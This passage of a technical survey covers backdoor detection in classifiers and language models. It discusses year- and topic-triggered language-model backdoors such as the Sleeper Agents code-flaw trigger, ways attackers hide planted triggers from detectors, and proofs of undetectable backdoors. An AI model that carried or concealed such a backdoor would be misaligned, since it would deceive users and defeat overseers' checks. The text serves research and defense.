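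Inserting a string of 12 characters therefore takes 12 edits, however long the texts are. Two unrelated film reviews of 500 characters each can easily be several hundred edits apart, mostly because they describe different films. By this measure, almost any short insertion is far smaller than the separation between positive and negative reviews. But inserting "not" and a space takes only 4 edits and can rightly turn a positive sentence into a negative one. The inequality in Proposition 4.1 holds easily for short text triggers, so it gives an examiner almost no help in deciding whether a flip is planted.

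Embedding distance compares meaning instead. A trained model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. A paraphrase therefore usually counts as a small change, even if it replaces every word. But the distance depends on which model computes the embeddings, and opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe" can also be close because people use them in similar contexts.

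Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, use both ideas in a detector for fixed phrases, but they treat robustness rather than size as evidence of planting. After finding phrases that the model continues with unusual confidence, they change the case or add a punctuation mark. They expect a planted trigger to survive these edits and an accidental one to produce a different output. They also append harmless requests such as "Reply in English" and measure how much the output changes, using a combination of embedding similarity and shared words.

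### Topics, styles and dates

Semantic triggers in language models show how much the two distances can differ. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The two prompts differ by one character, the smallest possible edit. But a clean model's answer should also change with that character when it is asked how old a person born in 2000 will turn that year.

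A backdoor can be triggered by a topic, without any fixed wording. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies virtual prompt injection, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that the model gives certain outputs whenever a user raises a chosen topic. If the topic were nuclear power, both "Should we build more reactors?" and "Is uranium mining safe?" would trigger the backdoor, even though they share no words.

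As with green cars, the comparison is between two natural subsets, prompts about the topic and all other prompts. These are far apart in edits and usually in meaning, so the transport criterion doesn't flag the behavior. Two individual prompts can still be very close, since replacing "solar" with "nuclear" takes four edits, but the answer should change with the question. An examiner would have to judge whether the new answer is biased, and people may disagree about that, though they wouldn't disagree about whether a car is a bird.

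A change of style, by contrast, can be large in edits but small in meaning. For example, rewriting a review in an archaic style can change most of its words and leave its opinion intact. The attacks tested in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) include some triggered by style or sentence structure.

An ordinary sentence can also be a trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that suggests the next word as people type, so that it completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". They inserted ten such completions at once, and each worked at least 90% of the time right after the attack. "Delicious" is a sensible suggestion here, and only the model's strong preference for it is planted.

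The example of two people in one photograph also has a counterpart in text. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes an attack that places several key phrases in different parts of a prompt and activates the backdoor only when all of them are present. A search that tries one phrase at a time gives no sign that any of them is part of the trigger.

A detector also needs to measure how much the output changes, because a text generator doesn't choose from a short list of classes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares models before and after further training, includes a test model with a fixed trigger. When the trigger is present, the model answers as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. Most of the answer may be correct, so a detector that flags only a complete change of output could miss the behavior.

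### Recent detectors for language models

Most detection results from 2025 and 2026 concern fixed strings, which are easier to study than topics. Even fixed strings are hard to find by search, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. Bhasin and colleagues point out that in recent competitions, optimization methods struggled to reconstruct the real triggers. They often found other strings that also made the model misbehave, the textual equivalent of accidental patches.

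Lyu found that trigger words draw an unusual share of a backdoored model's attention, and built one detector on this effect and another on the model's output scores. The attention detector seems less suited to a trigger that is a topic, because a topic may not depend on any particular word.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It breaks the models' internal activity into simpler features, some of which distinguish triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But many of these features only detect the trigger: switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. The experiment started from known triggers, so it doesn't show that an examiner could find an unknown one this way.

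In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied similar backdoors in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They identified the ten attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten that normally encode the output language. The two lists shared between three and six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as shared heads divided by distinct heads across the two lists.

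Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the planted behavior reuses the model's existing language machinery, and suggest that defenses could exploit this connection. The reuse could also make an examiner's work harder, since activity in those heads is normal whenever a model changes language for a legitimate reason.

Once someone has a list of likely triggers, a filter can check prompts before they reach the model. The filter in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) is instructed to catch both exact matches and text with a similar meaning. Matching by meaning could catch a topic or a reworded trigger that string matching would miss. But it needs a threshold for similarity, and if the trigger is a whole topic, the filter will block everyone who asks about it.

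## Tests based on features and tasks instead of pixels

An examiner can compare images by the activity inside the suspect classifier instead of by their pixel values, just as embedding distance can replace edit distance for texts. With this better ground cost, the transport criterion might still work.

### Distance between internal features

Liu and colleagues treat a classifier as two functions. The first, g, turns an image into features (the activity of the units in one hidden layer). The second, h, turns those features into a class. If the ground cost is |g(x) − g(y)|, the class separation is the least average distance that the features of source images must move to match those of target images.

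Comparing features instead of pixels should help with fine-grained classes. A model that labels both blue octagons correctly has to give them different features, because h always assigns the same class to identical features. Training also tends to discard information about the street behind a sign, which doesn't help predict the label. Two classes that differ by one small symbol can therefore be far apart in features, and background differences are less likely to hide that gap in a small sample.

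But the new ground cost also changes the other side of the inequality. To flip the output, a trigger must change the features enough for h to choose another class, so a trigger that is small in pixels may not be small in features.

Suppose a backdoored sign classifier uses three features. A responds to the source class's symbol, B to the target class's symbol and C to a planted sticker. The model outputs the target class when B + 2C exceeds A + 0.5. Source signs have the features (1, 0, 0) and target signs (0, 2, 0), so the classes are √5 (about 2.2) apart. The sticker raises C from 0 to 1. Even if the sticker covers only a few pixels, that shift is nearly half the class separation, not "far smaller" than it.

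The ratio also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If someone divides C by 100 and multiplies its weight in the next layer by 100, the model gives the same output on every input, but the sticker's shift falls from 1 to 0.01. Dividing each feature by its usual spread on clean images would remove most such differences, but this would not work for C if clean images never activate it, because its spread would be zero.

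If an accidental trigger consists of target-class features, it should move images close to real target-class images in feature space, whereas a planted trigger can move them elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested this in two TrojAI models, one backdoored and one clean (the octagon model). In each, they averaged the features of target images and, separately, those of source images stamped with the patch that ABS had found, then measured the distance between the two averages. They expected the distance to be smaller in the clean model, but it was 0.74 there and 0.59 in the backdoored one.

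In the three-feature example, the sticker gives a source sign the features (1, 0, 1), at a distance of 2.4 from the target signs. In a clean model that ignores C, a patch showing the target symbol gives (1, 2, 0), at a distance of only 1. But if this patch also raises eight other features by 1 each, none of which affects the output, the distance grows to 3, and the accidental trigger seems more foreign to the target class than the planted one.

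Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only the 10% of features that a standard attribution method ranked as most important to the model's output. The two distances were then almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.21. A feature can be important for a class without separating it from another class. A blue border, for example, would be important for both octagons.

Plain feature distance has some use as a filter. For the patch triggers in round 2 of TrojAI, it removed 125 of ABS's 218 false alarms, but also 66 of its 254 correct detections of backdoored models.

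A more basic weakness is that the features come from the suspect model, so whoever trained the model also shaped the measure. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) showed that an attacker can train a model to give triggered and clean inputs similar features.

An examiner could take the features from a trusted model instead. A planted sticker might then barely change them, while a new symbol on an octagon would change them a lot, as the criterion requires. But inputs that exploit the suspect model's accidental weaknesses might also barely change them, so the examiner still couldn't tell planted flips from accidental ones. The examiner would also need a trusted model that recognizes the same fine distinctions as the suspect model.

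### Which features a trigger changes

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, filter the patches a scanner finds with EX-RAY, which identifies which features have to change, not how far they move. They explain the idea with two people in a face-recognition model. The nose distinguishes them if swapping their noses is both sufficient and necessary to make the model swap their names. Swapping noses and mouths together would also work, but the mouths are not distinctive because the swap works without them.

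The method applies this test to hidden features in three steps:

1. Take clean images of the source and target classes, and find the smallest set of features whose exchange makes the model label each class as the other. This set, M₁, represents the natural difference between the classes.
2. Do the same with source images and their own triggered copies. This set, M₂, represents the features that the trigger uses.
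3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap enough, treat the trigger as natural. If not, treat it as planted.

Each set is a mask, a list with one number between 0 and 1 for every feature. A 1 means a complete exchange, a 0 means none, and anything in between means a blend. For a source image s and a target image t, the mask M has to satisfy both of these conditions:

h((1 − M) · g(s) + M · g(t)) = target class

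h((1 − M) · g(t) + M · g(s)) = source class

The search starts with every entry at 1. This swaps all the features, so it must work if the model labels both images correctly. The search then reduces the sum of the entries as far as it can while keeping both conditions true.

In the three-feature example, exchanging B alone is enough to swap the source and target classes, so M₁ contains only B. The sticker changes only C, so M₂ contains only C. The masks don't overlap, so EX-RAY would report a planted trigger. For the clean model's patch, M₂ contains only B, because the eight irrelevant features drop out. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect the masks, because the exchange copies the feature's value from one image to the other.

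When mask entries are fractions, the overlap is the sum, over all features, of the smaller of the two entries. The trigger counts as natural if the overlap exceeds a fixed share of the smaller mask's total. With few clean images, two searches can find different features that have the same effect. Liu and colleagues therefore try each mask in the other's place, and also count the trigger as natural if the exchanges still work on more than 80% of the images in every direction.

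Both conditions are needed because a patch can flip a clean model's prediction by hiding source features as well as by adding target features. In one clean model from round 3, the two-way masks shared many entries, but masks based on a single direction shared only one, which would have suggested a planted trigger.

This test handles some accidental weaknesses as well as look-alike classes. Suppose a clean model has learned to recognize cows partly by the grass around them, so a patch of grass makes it label a camel as a cow. A person would call that a mistake, but grass is one of the features this model uses to separate cows from camels, so M₁ should contain it. The test can fail if the accidental trigger uses features that don't normally separate the two classes.

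The table shows how many backdoored models each method caught, followed by how many clean models it flagged. A filter trigger changes the colors or style of the whole image.

| Test set (backdoored, clean) | ABS alone | ABS with plain feature distance | ABS with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patches (276, 552) | 254, 218 | 188, 93 | 198, 19 |
| Round 2, filters (276, 552) | 260, 293 | 153, 123 | 204, 32 |
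| Round 3, patches (252, 504) | 235, 208 | 210, 111 | 200, 46 |
| Round 3, filters (252, 504) | 213, 334 | 133, 123 | 149, 39 |
| Round 4, patches (143, 504) | 137, 355 | 73, 137 | 105, 53 |
| Round 4, filters (361, 504) | 331, 376 | 208, 217 | 242, 46 |
| ImageNet, patches (7, 17) | 7, 7 | 7, 0 | 7, 0 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of ABS's false alarms, but also dismissed between 0% and 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. The perfect result comes from the small ImageNet test, where plain distance did equally well. On the TrojAI test sets, whose answers were hidden from competitors, adding EX-RAY raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

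In the earlier example, where 10 of the 1,000 models in a repository have backdoors, about 17% of EX-RAY's alarms would be correct at the round 2 rates for patches, compared with about 2% of those from ABS alone.

Because the test no longer depends on size, the scanner can search for much larger patches and use EX-RAY to discard the accidental ones. Liu and colleagues let patches cover up to half the image when looking for composite triggers, which combine features of ordinary classes. Accuracy on five image sets was 83% to 88%, compared with 58% to 70% for ABS with its best size limit. For reflection triggers, they let patches cover up to a quarter of the image, and accuracy was 80% to 85%, compared with 55% to 68% for ABS.

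EX-RAY did less well against the semantic backdoors in other teams' tests. It checks only triggers that a scanner has already found, so it can't recover a backdoor the scanner missed.

### Triggers made from real class features

A planted trigger passes as natural if it uses the features that separate the two classes. This can happen by chance. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the main difference between the source and target signs was a red or white border, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY found a large overlap between the trigger's features and those separating the signs, so it classified the model as clean.

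An attacker can also do it on purpose. Liu and colleagues cut pieces of different sizes from a picture of a dog, used them as triggers and made "dog" the target class. They trained 10 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each trigger size.

| Size of the dog patch | Attack success rate in clean models | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 10 of 10 |
| 120 | 56% | 10 of 10 |
| 160 | 63% | 8 of 10 |
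| 200 | 70% | 5 of 10 |

The false-alarm rate on 20 clean models was 10% throughout. Liu and colleagues argue that the largest patch hardly counts as an attack, because it already flips 70% of images in clean models. An attacker has less to gain from planting a backdoor the more its trigger resembles the target class, as with the trivial trigger that replaces a cat with a dog.

This is a good argument about security, but a weaker one about tampering. If sizes are in pixels, the largest patch covers about a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image, so a person might still recognize the original object. An attacker who raises the success rate from 70% to nearly 100% has changed the model, and EX-RAY missed that change in half the cases. An examiner can therefore treat a lack of overlap as evidence of a planted backdoor, but shouldn't rule one out because there is overlap.

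Liu and colleagues also trained a backdoored model to give triggered images features like those of the target class. With strong pressure toward similarity, they still detected the backdoor, but the false-alarm rate on clean models rose to 65%. The backdoored model's accuracy also fell from 89% under the weakest pressure to 82%. Each setting had only one backdoored model, so this is limited evidence about how much hiding a backdoor reduces accuracy.

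### Comparing whole tasks

Tang and colleagues compare everything the backdoored model does with everything a benign model would do. They describe a task as a joint distribution over inputs and labels, which specifies how likely each input is to appear with each label. Let D be the benign task and D′ the backdoor task. The backdoor distance is

d(D, D′) = Σ max(0, D′(x, y) − D(x, y)),

summed over all pairs of an input x and a label y. (For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral.) In words, it is the total extra probability that the backdoor task gives to some pairs, which it must take away from others. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks that have no pairs in common.

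Reese and colleagues call this the total variation distance. It is also a transport cost, with a ground cost of 0 between identical pairs and 1 between different ones. Changing one pixel therefore counts the same as replacing the whole picture. A trigger's size matters only through its effect on how likely the triggered images are.

Four quantities determine the distance:

- the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger is meant to work;
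- β, how often triggered inputs appear in the backdoor task, relative to how often their clean originals appear in the benign task;
- κ, how many times rarer triggered inputs are than their originals in ordinary data;
- Δ, how much the two tasks' outputs differ on triggered inputs.

Suppose the source class makes up 10% of all images, and triggered images appear a tenth as often as clean source images. Triggered images then have a weight of 0.01, which becomes 0.0099 after rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If ordinary data never contains such images, all of that probability is extra and the backdoor distance is 0.0099. If ordinary data contains them, some of the probability was already there, and the distance also depends on how different the outputs are.

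To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by β and by the share of inputs that the trigger affects, which gives 0.99 in this example. For each of four image sets, they tested six detectors on 200 backdoored models per attack and 200 benign ones. They define detectability as the accuracy of the best detector, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with a separate column for the accuracy of K-Arm, the scanner that searches for small patches.

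| Planted trigger | Average Euclidean length | Backdoor distance, rescaled | K-Arm accuracy | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.37 | 0.98 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sinusoidal wave | 2.72 | 0.99 | 62% | 1.00 |
| Trained to resemble clean inputs in features | 2.86 | 0.67 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Designed for a low backdoor distance | 3.13 | 0.37 | 59% | 0.27 |
| Pattern that varies with each image | 5.96 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.97 |
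| Composite of two images | 17.37 | 1.00 | 57% | 1.00 |

The length of the trigger is a poor guide to detectability. The composite is much longer than the patch, yet at least one detector made no mistakes on each. The hardest backdoor to detect has a trigger only slightly longer than the patch. Length would seem to matter more if K-Arm were the only detector tested, because it catches the patch every time and does little better than guessing on the composite.

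Detectability follows the backdoor distance much more closely, with a correlation of 0.978 across all six attacks and four image sets. However, both measures were at least 0.92 in 16 of the 24 cases, so the correlation comes mostly from how much two attacks differ from the rest. In a more convincing second experiment, Tang and colleagues adjusted one attack to nine target distances on CIFAR-10, and the correlation was 0.980.

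The individual distances are less reliable than these correlations suggest. To estimate κ, Tang and colleagues had to estimate how likely individual images are, using an image-generating model. For the attack with a distance of 0.37, they put κ at about 22, but triggered images were only about 10 times rarer than their originals in the backdoor task. More than half of the triggered images' probability must then be extra, whatever labels they get, so the rescaled distance should be at least 0.53, and the estimates of κ and the distance cannot both be right.

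### Why a small distance can help the attacker

Under the transport criterion, a small input shift reveals a planted backdoor, but a small backdoor distance makes one harder to find because the tampered model behaves almost like a benign one. At a distance of zero, the two tasks would be identical and there would be nothing to detect.

W(P, P′) compares clean inputs with triggered inputs and doesn't involve labels, while the backdoor distance compares a benign task with a backdoored one, including their labels. A tiny sticker that a benign model ignores can therefore have a small W(P, P′) but a large backdoor distance, and this case is easy for detectors. A planted response changes less when a benign model is already unsure about the triggered images, so the hardest backdoors to find are those that most resemble accidental weaknesses.

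Tang and colleagues conclude that a detector should consider differences in inputs and outputs together. Their distance can't serve as that detector, because computing it requires the trigger, the rate at which the attacker used it and a benign model for comparison. Researchers can use it afterward to explain why some backdoors escaped detection.

Reese and colleagues describe two further effects in real models. Slightly altered copies of a trigger may also activate the backdoor, and training can change the model's outputs on some inputs that contain no trigger. Both effects tend to increase the backdoor distance, so an imprecisely planted backdoor should be easier to detect.

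### Many triggers for one backdoor

All these comparisons start from a particular trigger, but a planted backdoor can respond to more than one. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, produced several effective alternative triggers for image classifiers without knowing the original trigger or seeing the training data. To make them, a person picked out colors or pieces from images that an algorithm had altered to change the model's output. In a user study, people could easily use the method to recognize backdoored classifiers.

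In March 2026, Abad and colleagues offered the explanation that different patterns can move a model's features in the same planted direction. To find that direction, they subtract the average features of clean images from the average features of the same images with the original trigger, then scale the result to length 1.

One test of the direction changed the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images, without editing any pixels, in a network with a planted patch trigger. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. This is good evidence that the direction carries the planted behavior in that network.

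Next, they searched for new changes to each image that produced the target class and moved the features in this direction. On the CIFAR-10 network backdoored with the patch, the search succeeded for 99.78% of images when each value could change by up to 32 brightness levels. The summed change could be as large as 385, compared with at most 27 for the original 3-by-3 patch. One backdoor can therefore have triggers of very different sizes, so the size of a recovered trigger may differ from that of the trigger the attacker chose.

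The smallest change that alters an image's classification may not involve the backdoor. When Abad and colleagues searched for any wrong output instead of a particular one, the backdoor's target was among the least common results. For one backdoor that warps images, only about 1% of the altered images were classified as the target, because another class was easier to reach for most images.

The new search still worked after repairs removed the original trigger's effect. After one type of repair, the original triggers succeeded on only 9% to 21% of CIFAR-10 images, but the search still reached the target class on 74% to 87%. After another, the original triggers succeeded on 8% to 10% and the search on 63% to 85%. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defense has to remove the planted direction, not just the response to one pattern.

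These success rates alone don't prove that the backdoor survived. The search computes a separate change for each image, as an adversarial attack does. An ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target class, with no information about the planted direction, succeeded on 98.18% of images in the unrepaired patch model, using changes of at most 8 levels. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may use a shortcut unrelated to the backdoor, so they add the planted direction to their search. But a search that rewards movement in one direction will tend to find changes that produce that movement. They also tested the original triggers on clean models, where success was no better than chance, but this doesn't measure how often the guided search would succeed on those models.

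An examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the planted direction in this way. Clean models also have directions that lead to a class, so finding one isn't enough to show a backdoor. For example, moving from the average features of cats toward those of dogs should eventually make a clean model answer "dog". The examiner would have to show that the suspicious direction consists of something other than dog features. EX-RAY tests for this, but it becomes unreliable when the attacker builds the trigger from parts of a dog.

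## What cannot be told from the model alone

A trigger cut from a picture of a dog is hard to identify as a trigger because it is also a real dog feature. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a defender cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assuming something about the training data or the attack.

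### Hats on cats

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture from another class. Every poisoned picture still shows a cat and has the right label, so a dataset that nobody had tampered with could happen to contain just as many cats in hats, and a model trained on it would learn the same shortcut.

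Natural backdoors need no poisoning at all. For example, adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes models more likely to answer "deer".

These examples are not a proof, and most defenders know something about photographs. But every defense depends on some knowledge of this kind. Some defenses assume that triggered images form a separate cluster in the network's features, and others assume that poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones. The transport criterion assumes that triggers are small, but a hat used as a trigger can be large.

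### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a hat. Let g(k) be the average margin by which models prefer the given label on images with the feature, when exactly k other images with the feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such image:

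s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If the average margin is −2.0 with 100 hat pictures and −1.9 with 101, the hat's strength as a feature at 100 pictures is 0.1. Pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while sky and grass are weak ones.

An effective backdoor must raise g from a low value with no poisoned images to a high value with all of them, so its strength must be high at some point in between. If a natural feature that appears in the same number of images were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first.

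To find the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks per experiment, each on a random subset of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. They estimated how much each training image affects the output on every other image, and searched for groups of images that strongly support one another. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one experiment) and trained a new model.

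Across eight experiments, the share of triggered images that kept their true label rose from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The best earlier method did slightly better in six experiments, but in the last one it raised the share only to 71%.

The assumption failed at first in one experiment, where 5% of the images had the trigger. Half of the training set contained about 1,250 triggered images, so many that adding more made no difference, and the trigger's strength was close to zero. Using 30% of the training set instead of half fixed the problem. A trigger can therefore be the strongest feature at one value of k and not at another.

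This approach works for triggers of any size, but it requires the training data, which an examiner of a finished model doesn't have. It also removes a fixed share of the images whether or not anyone poisoned them. In clean data, it would presumably remove images with a strong natural feature.

### No universal detector

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) models backdoor detection as a game with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the training set consists of N examples from a clean distribution P₀. If it lands tails, each example is drawn from a backdoored distribution P_b with probability γ, and from P₀ otherwise. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and must determine how the coin landed. Random guessing is wrong half the time. A universal detector must keep its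 error rate below some limit α for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b, without being told which pair was used.

Pichler and colleagues then make the detector's task easier. They give it the training data and an exact description of P₀, and they allow only pairs with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where β is small, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing on some pair. This is their no-free-lunch theorem. If the number of possible examples is a finite number |X|, a universal detector needs a training set of at least about

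N = √(β|X| ln(1/(2α))).

For an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001, that comes to about 10³⁶⁹⁷ images for CIFAR-10 and 10¹¹⁶ for a black-and-white version of MNIST. The number is small enough to be practical only for very small tables of data.

The square root also appears in the birthday problem. Suppose there are 10¹² possible examples, and clean data are spread evenly over all of them. The attacker secretly picks 10⁹ of them at random and draws the whole training set from those. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, yet 1,000 examples from either will almost certainly all be different, and any list of 1,000 different examples is equally likely under both. Only repeats could reveal the smaller set, and they become likely only after tens of thousands of examples.

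Real photographs are nothing like evenly spread examples, and the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector for small patches on traffic signs. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific cases. But no detector can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every dataset.

A detector can do much better if it knows P_b as well as P₀ and sees the training data. Let P₁ be the mixture of clean and backdoored examples. The lowest possible error rate is then

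(1 − TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ))/2,

where TV is the total variation distance and the superscript N means N independent examples. If 1% of the examples contain a trigger that never occurs in clean data, a single example leaves the error rate at 49.5%, but 1,000 examples reduce it to about 0.002%. A defender who doesn't know P_b can come close to this with enough clean examples, provided that the allowed distributions are limited enough for a detector to learn what unfamiliar data look like. But that defender, too, needs the training data.

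An attacker can also adapt to a known detector. Pichler and colleagues use two classes of points in a plane, with centers at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a detector that checks the data along one fixed direction. The attacker shifted and relabeled about half of the 150 examples while keeping the distribution along that direction the same, so the detector missed the backdoor. The transport criterion would have missed it too, because the shift comes to 3.09, which is more than the 2.83 between the class centers.

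Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must rely on assumptions about the attacker or the data. They also criticize earlier work for testing defenses almost entirely on backdoored models, without reporting how often the defenses flag clean ones.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Some backdoors stay hidden even from a defender who knows the attacker's exact method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.) The attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to flip the output on any input by changing that input slightly.

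They prove two main results, which differ in what the examiner can see:

- **Outputs only.** An attacker can backdoor any classifier so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
- **All weights and the training data.** An attacker can undetectably backdoor two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that certain well-studied mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

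The cryptographic assumption covers every efficient algorithm, including geometric tests. If an efficient test based on the transport criterion flagged 60% of the backdoored models but only 10% of the honestly trained ones, it would distinguish them and break the assumption. For these networks, the two rates must therefore be almost equal, so a flag barely changes the odds that a model was tampered with.

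This holds even though the planted shifts are small. For inputs with d values, the key in one construction changes an input by a Euclidean distance of about d^ε, and the attacker can make ε as small as they like. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with a distance of about √d for naturally occurring adversarial examples. But √d is an upper limit for classifiers in general, and much smaller changes can flip a particular model's output.

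Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the same construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that outperform the planted ones. Such a search must succeed about as often on networks of the same kind without a planted backdoor, because otherwise it would reveal which networks have one. Finding a small shift in such a network is therefore not evidence that a backdoor was planted.

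The 2022 proofs for examiners with full access don't cover the deep networks that most people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends undetectability to standard pretrained image classifiers. It uses a definition of "clean" under which any two models with the same outputs are either both clean or both not clean.

Backdoors are harder to hide for attackers who can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels. If training installs the rule, then the rule can be learned from labeled examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule.

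Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on all 16 positions through secret weights, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Attack and defense succeeded or failed together. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, so the result doesn't help an examiner decide whether a model has a backdoor at all.

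### How small a planted trigger can be

Poisoning can also plant very small triggers. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who adds the same shift to a fixed share of the training inputs and gives them all the target label. They count the attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

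The trigger has to move inputs to where clean inputs are rare. Otherwise, similar inputs have conflicting labels, and the model gets some of them wrong. The best direction for the shift is the one in which clean inputs vary least. In a simulation with two classes side by side, triggered inputs caused the fewest errors when the shift was perpendicular to the line between the class centers, so the best trigger didn't move inputs toward the target class at all.

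If each class follows a normal distribution that varies in every direction, the shift must have a Euclidean length on the order of √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. This length grows with n because a larger training set makes the clean model more accurate, which leaves less room for overlap. Going from a thousand examples to a million increases the required length by only about 41%.

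If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, there is no minimum size for a learnable shift in that direction. For example, suppose one corner pixel is black in every clean image. Any brightening of that pixel separates triggered images from all clean ones, and a flexible enough model can learn the difference from enough data. The same holds whenever the clean data lie in a subspace, such as a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, because an input shifted off the sheet can't match a clean one.

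Real training is less sensitive than this theorem allows. Wang and colleagues put a 2-by-2 patch in the corner of MNIST digits, where the pixels are almost always black. With a patch brightness of 1 out of 255, the attack success rate was 72% and accuracy on clean digits was only 82%. At a brightness of 30, both were 99%. Even at 30, the changes to the four pixels add up to only 0.47, where turning one black pixel white counts as 1.

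These results support Proposition 4.1 to the extent that planted triggers can be far smaller than the class separation. They don't show that attackers will choose small triggers, since larger ones work better in the same analysis.

The theorems also do not support the converse, that a flip caused by a small shift was planted. They describe models trained on poisoned data, not how clean models react to the same shift. If clean inputs never vary in some direction, clean training does not determine how the model responds to a shift in that direction. For example, in a simple linear classifier, the weight of a pixel that is always black in training stays at its random starting value unless the training procedure shrinks unused weights, so the model's reaction when that pixel lights up is a matter of chance.

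### Two models with the same weights

Suppose an attacker pastes hats onto cats, and an honest photographer happens to collect the same pictures. If both use the same training procedure and the same random numbers, their models have identical weights, but the attacker's model has a planted backdoor and the photographer's has a natural one. W(P, P′) and W(P, Q) are the same for both models, and so is the result of any other test on the weights or outputs, so any test that classifies the backdoor as planted or natural will be wrong about one of the models.

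Whether a backdoor was planted depends on the model's history and somebody's intent, whereas a distance describes the function that training produced. An exact coincidence like this one is very unlikely, but it shows that measuring the function better could not settle the question in every case.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues give a mathematical version of this problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Their defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger of an altered function or a random input to the original. Suppose each function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knows the trigger in advance can choose an original that outputs 1 on it, then plant the backdoor by moving the 1 to a random other input, so that the trigger now gives 0. In both cases the defender sees a function that outputs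 1 on a single input, together with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so the defender can do no better than guess.

Christiano and colleagues break this symmetry by requiring that the trigger be picked at random after the attacker has fixed the original function. Defense is then possible if the altered function differs from the original on a small enough share of inputs. That share depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times the share of inputs that may change.

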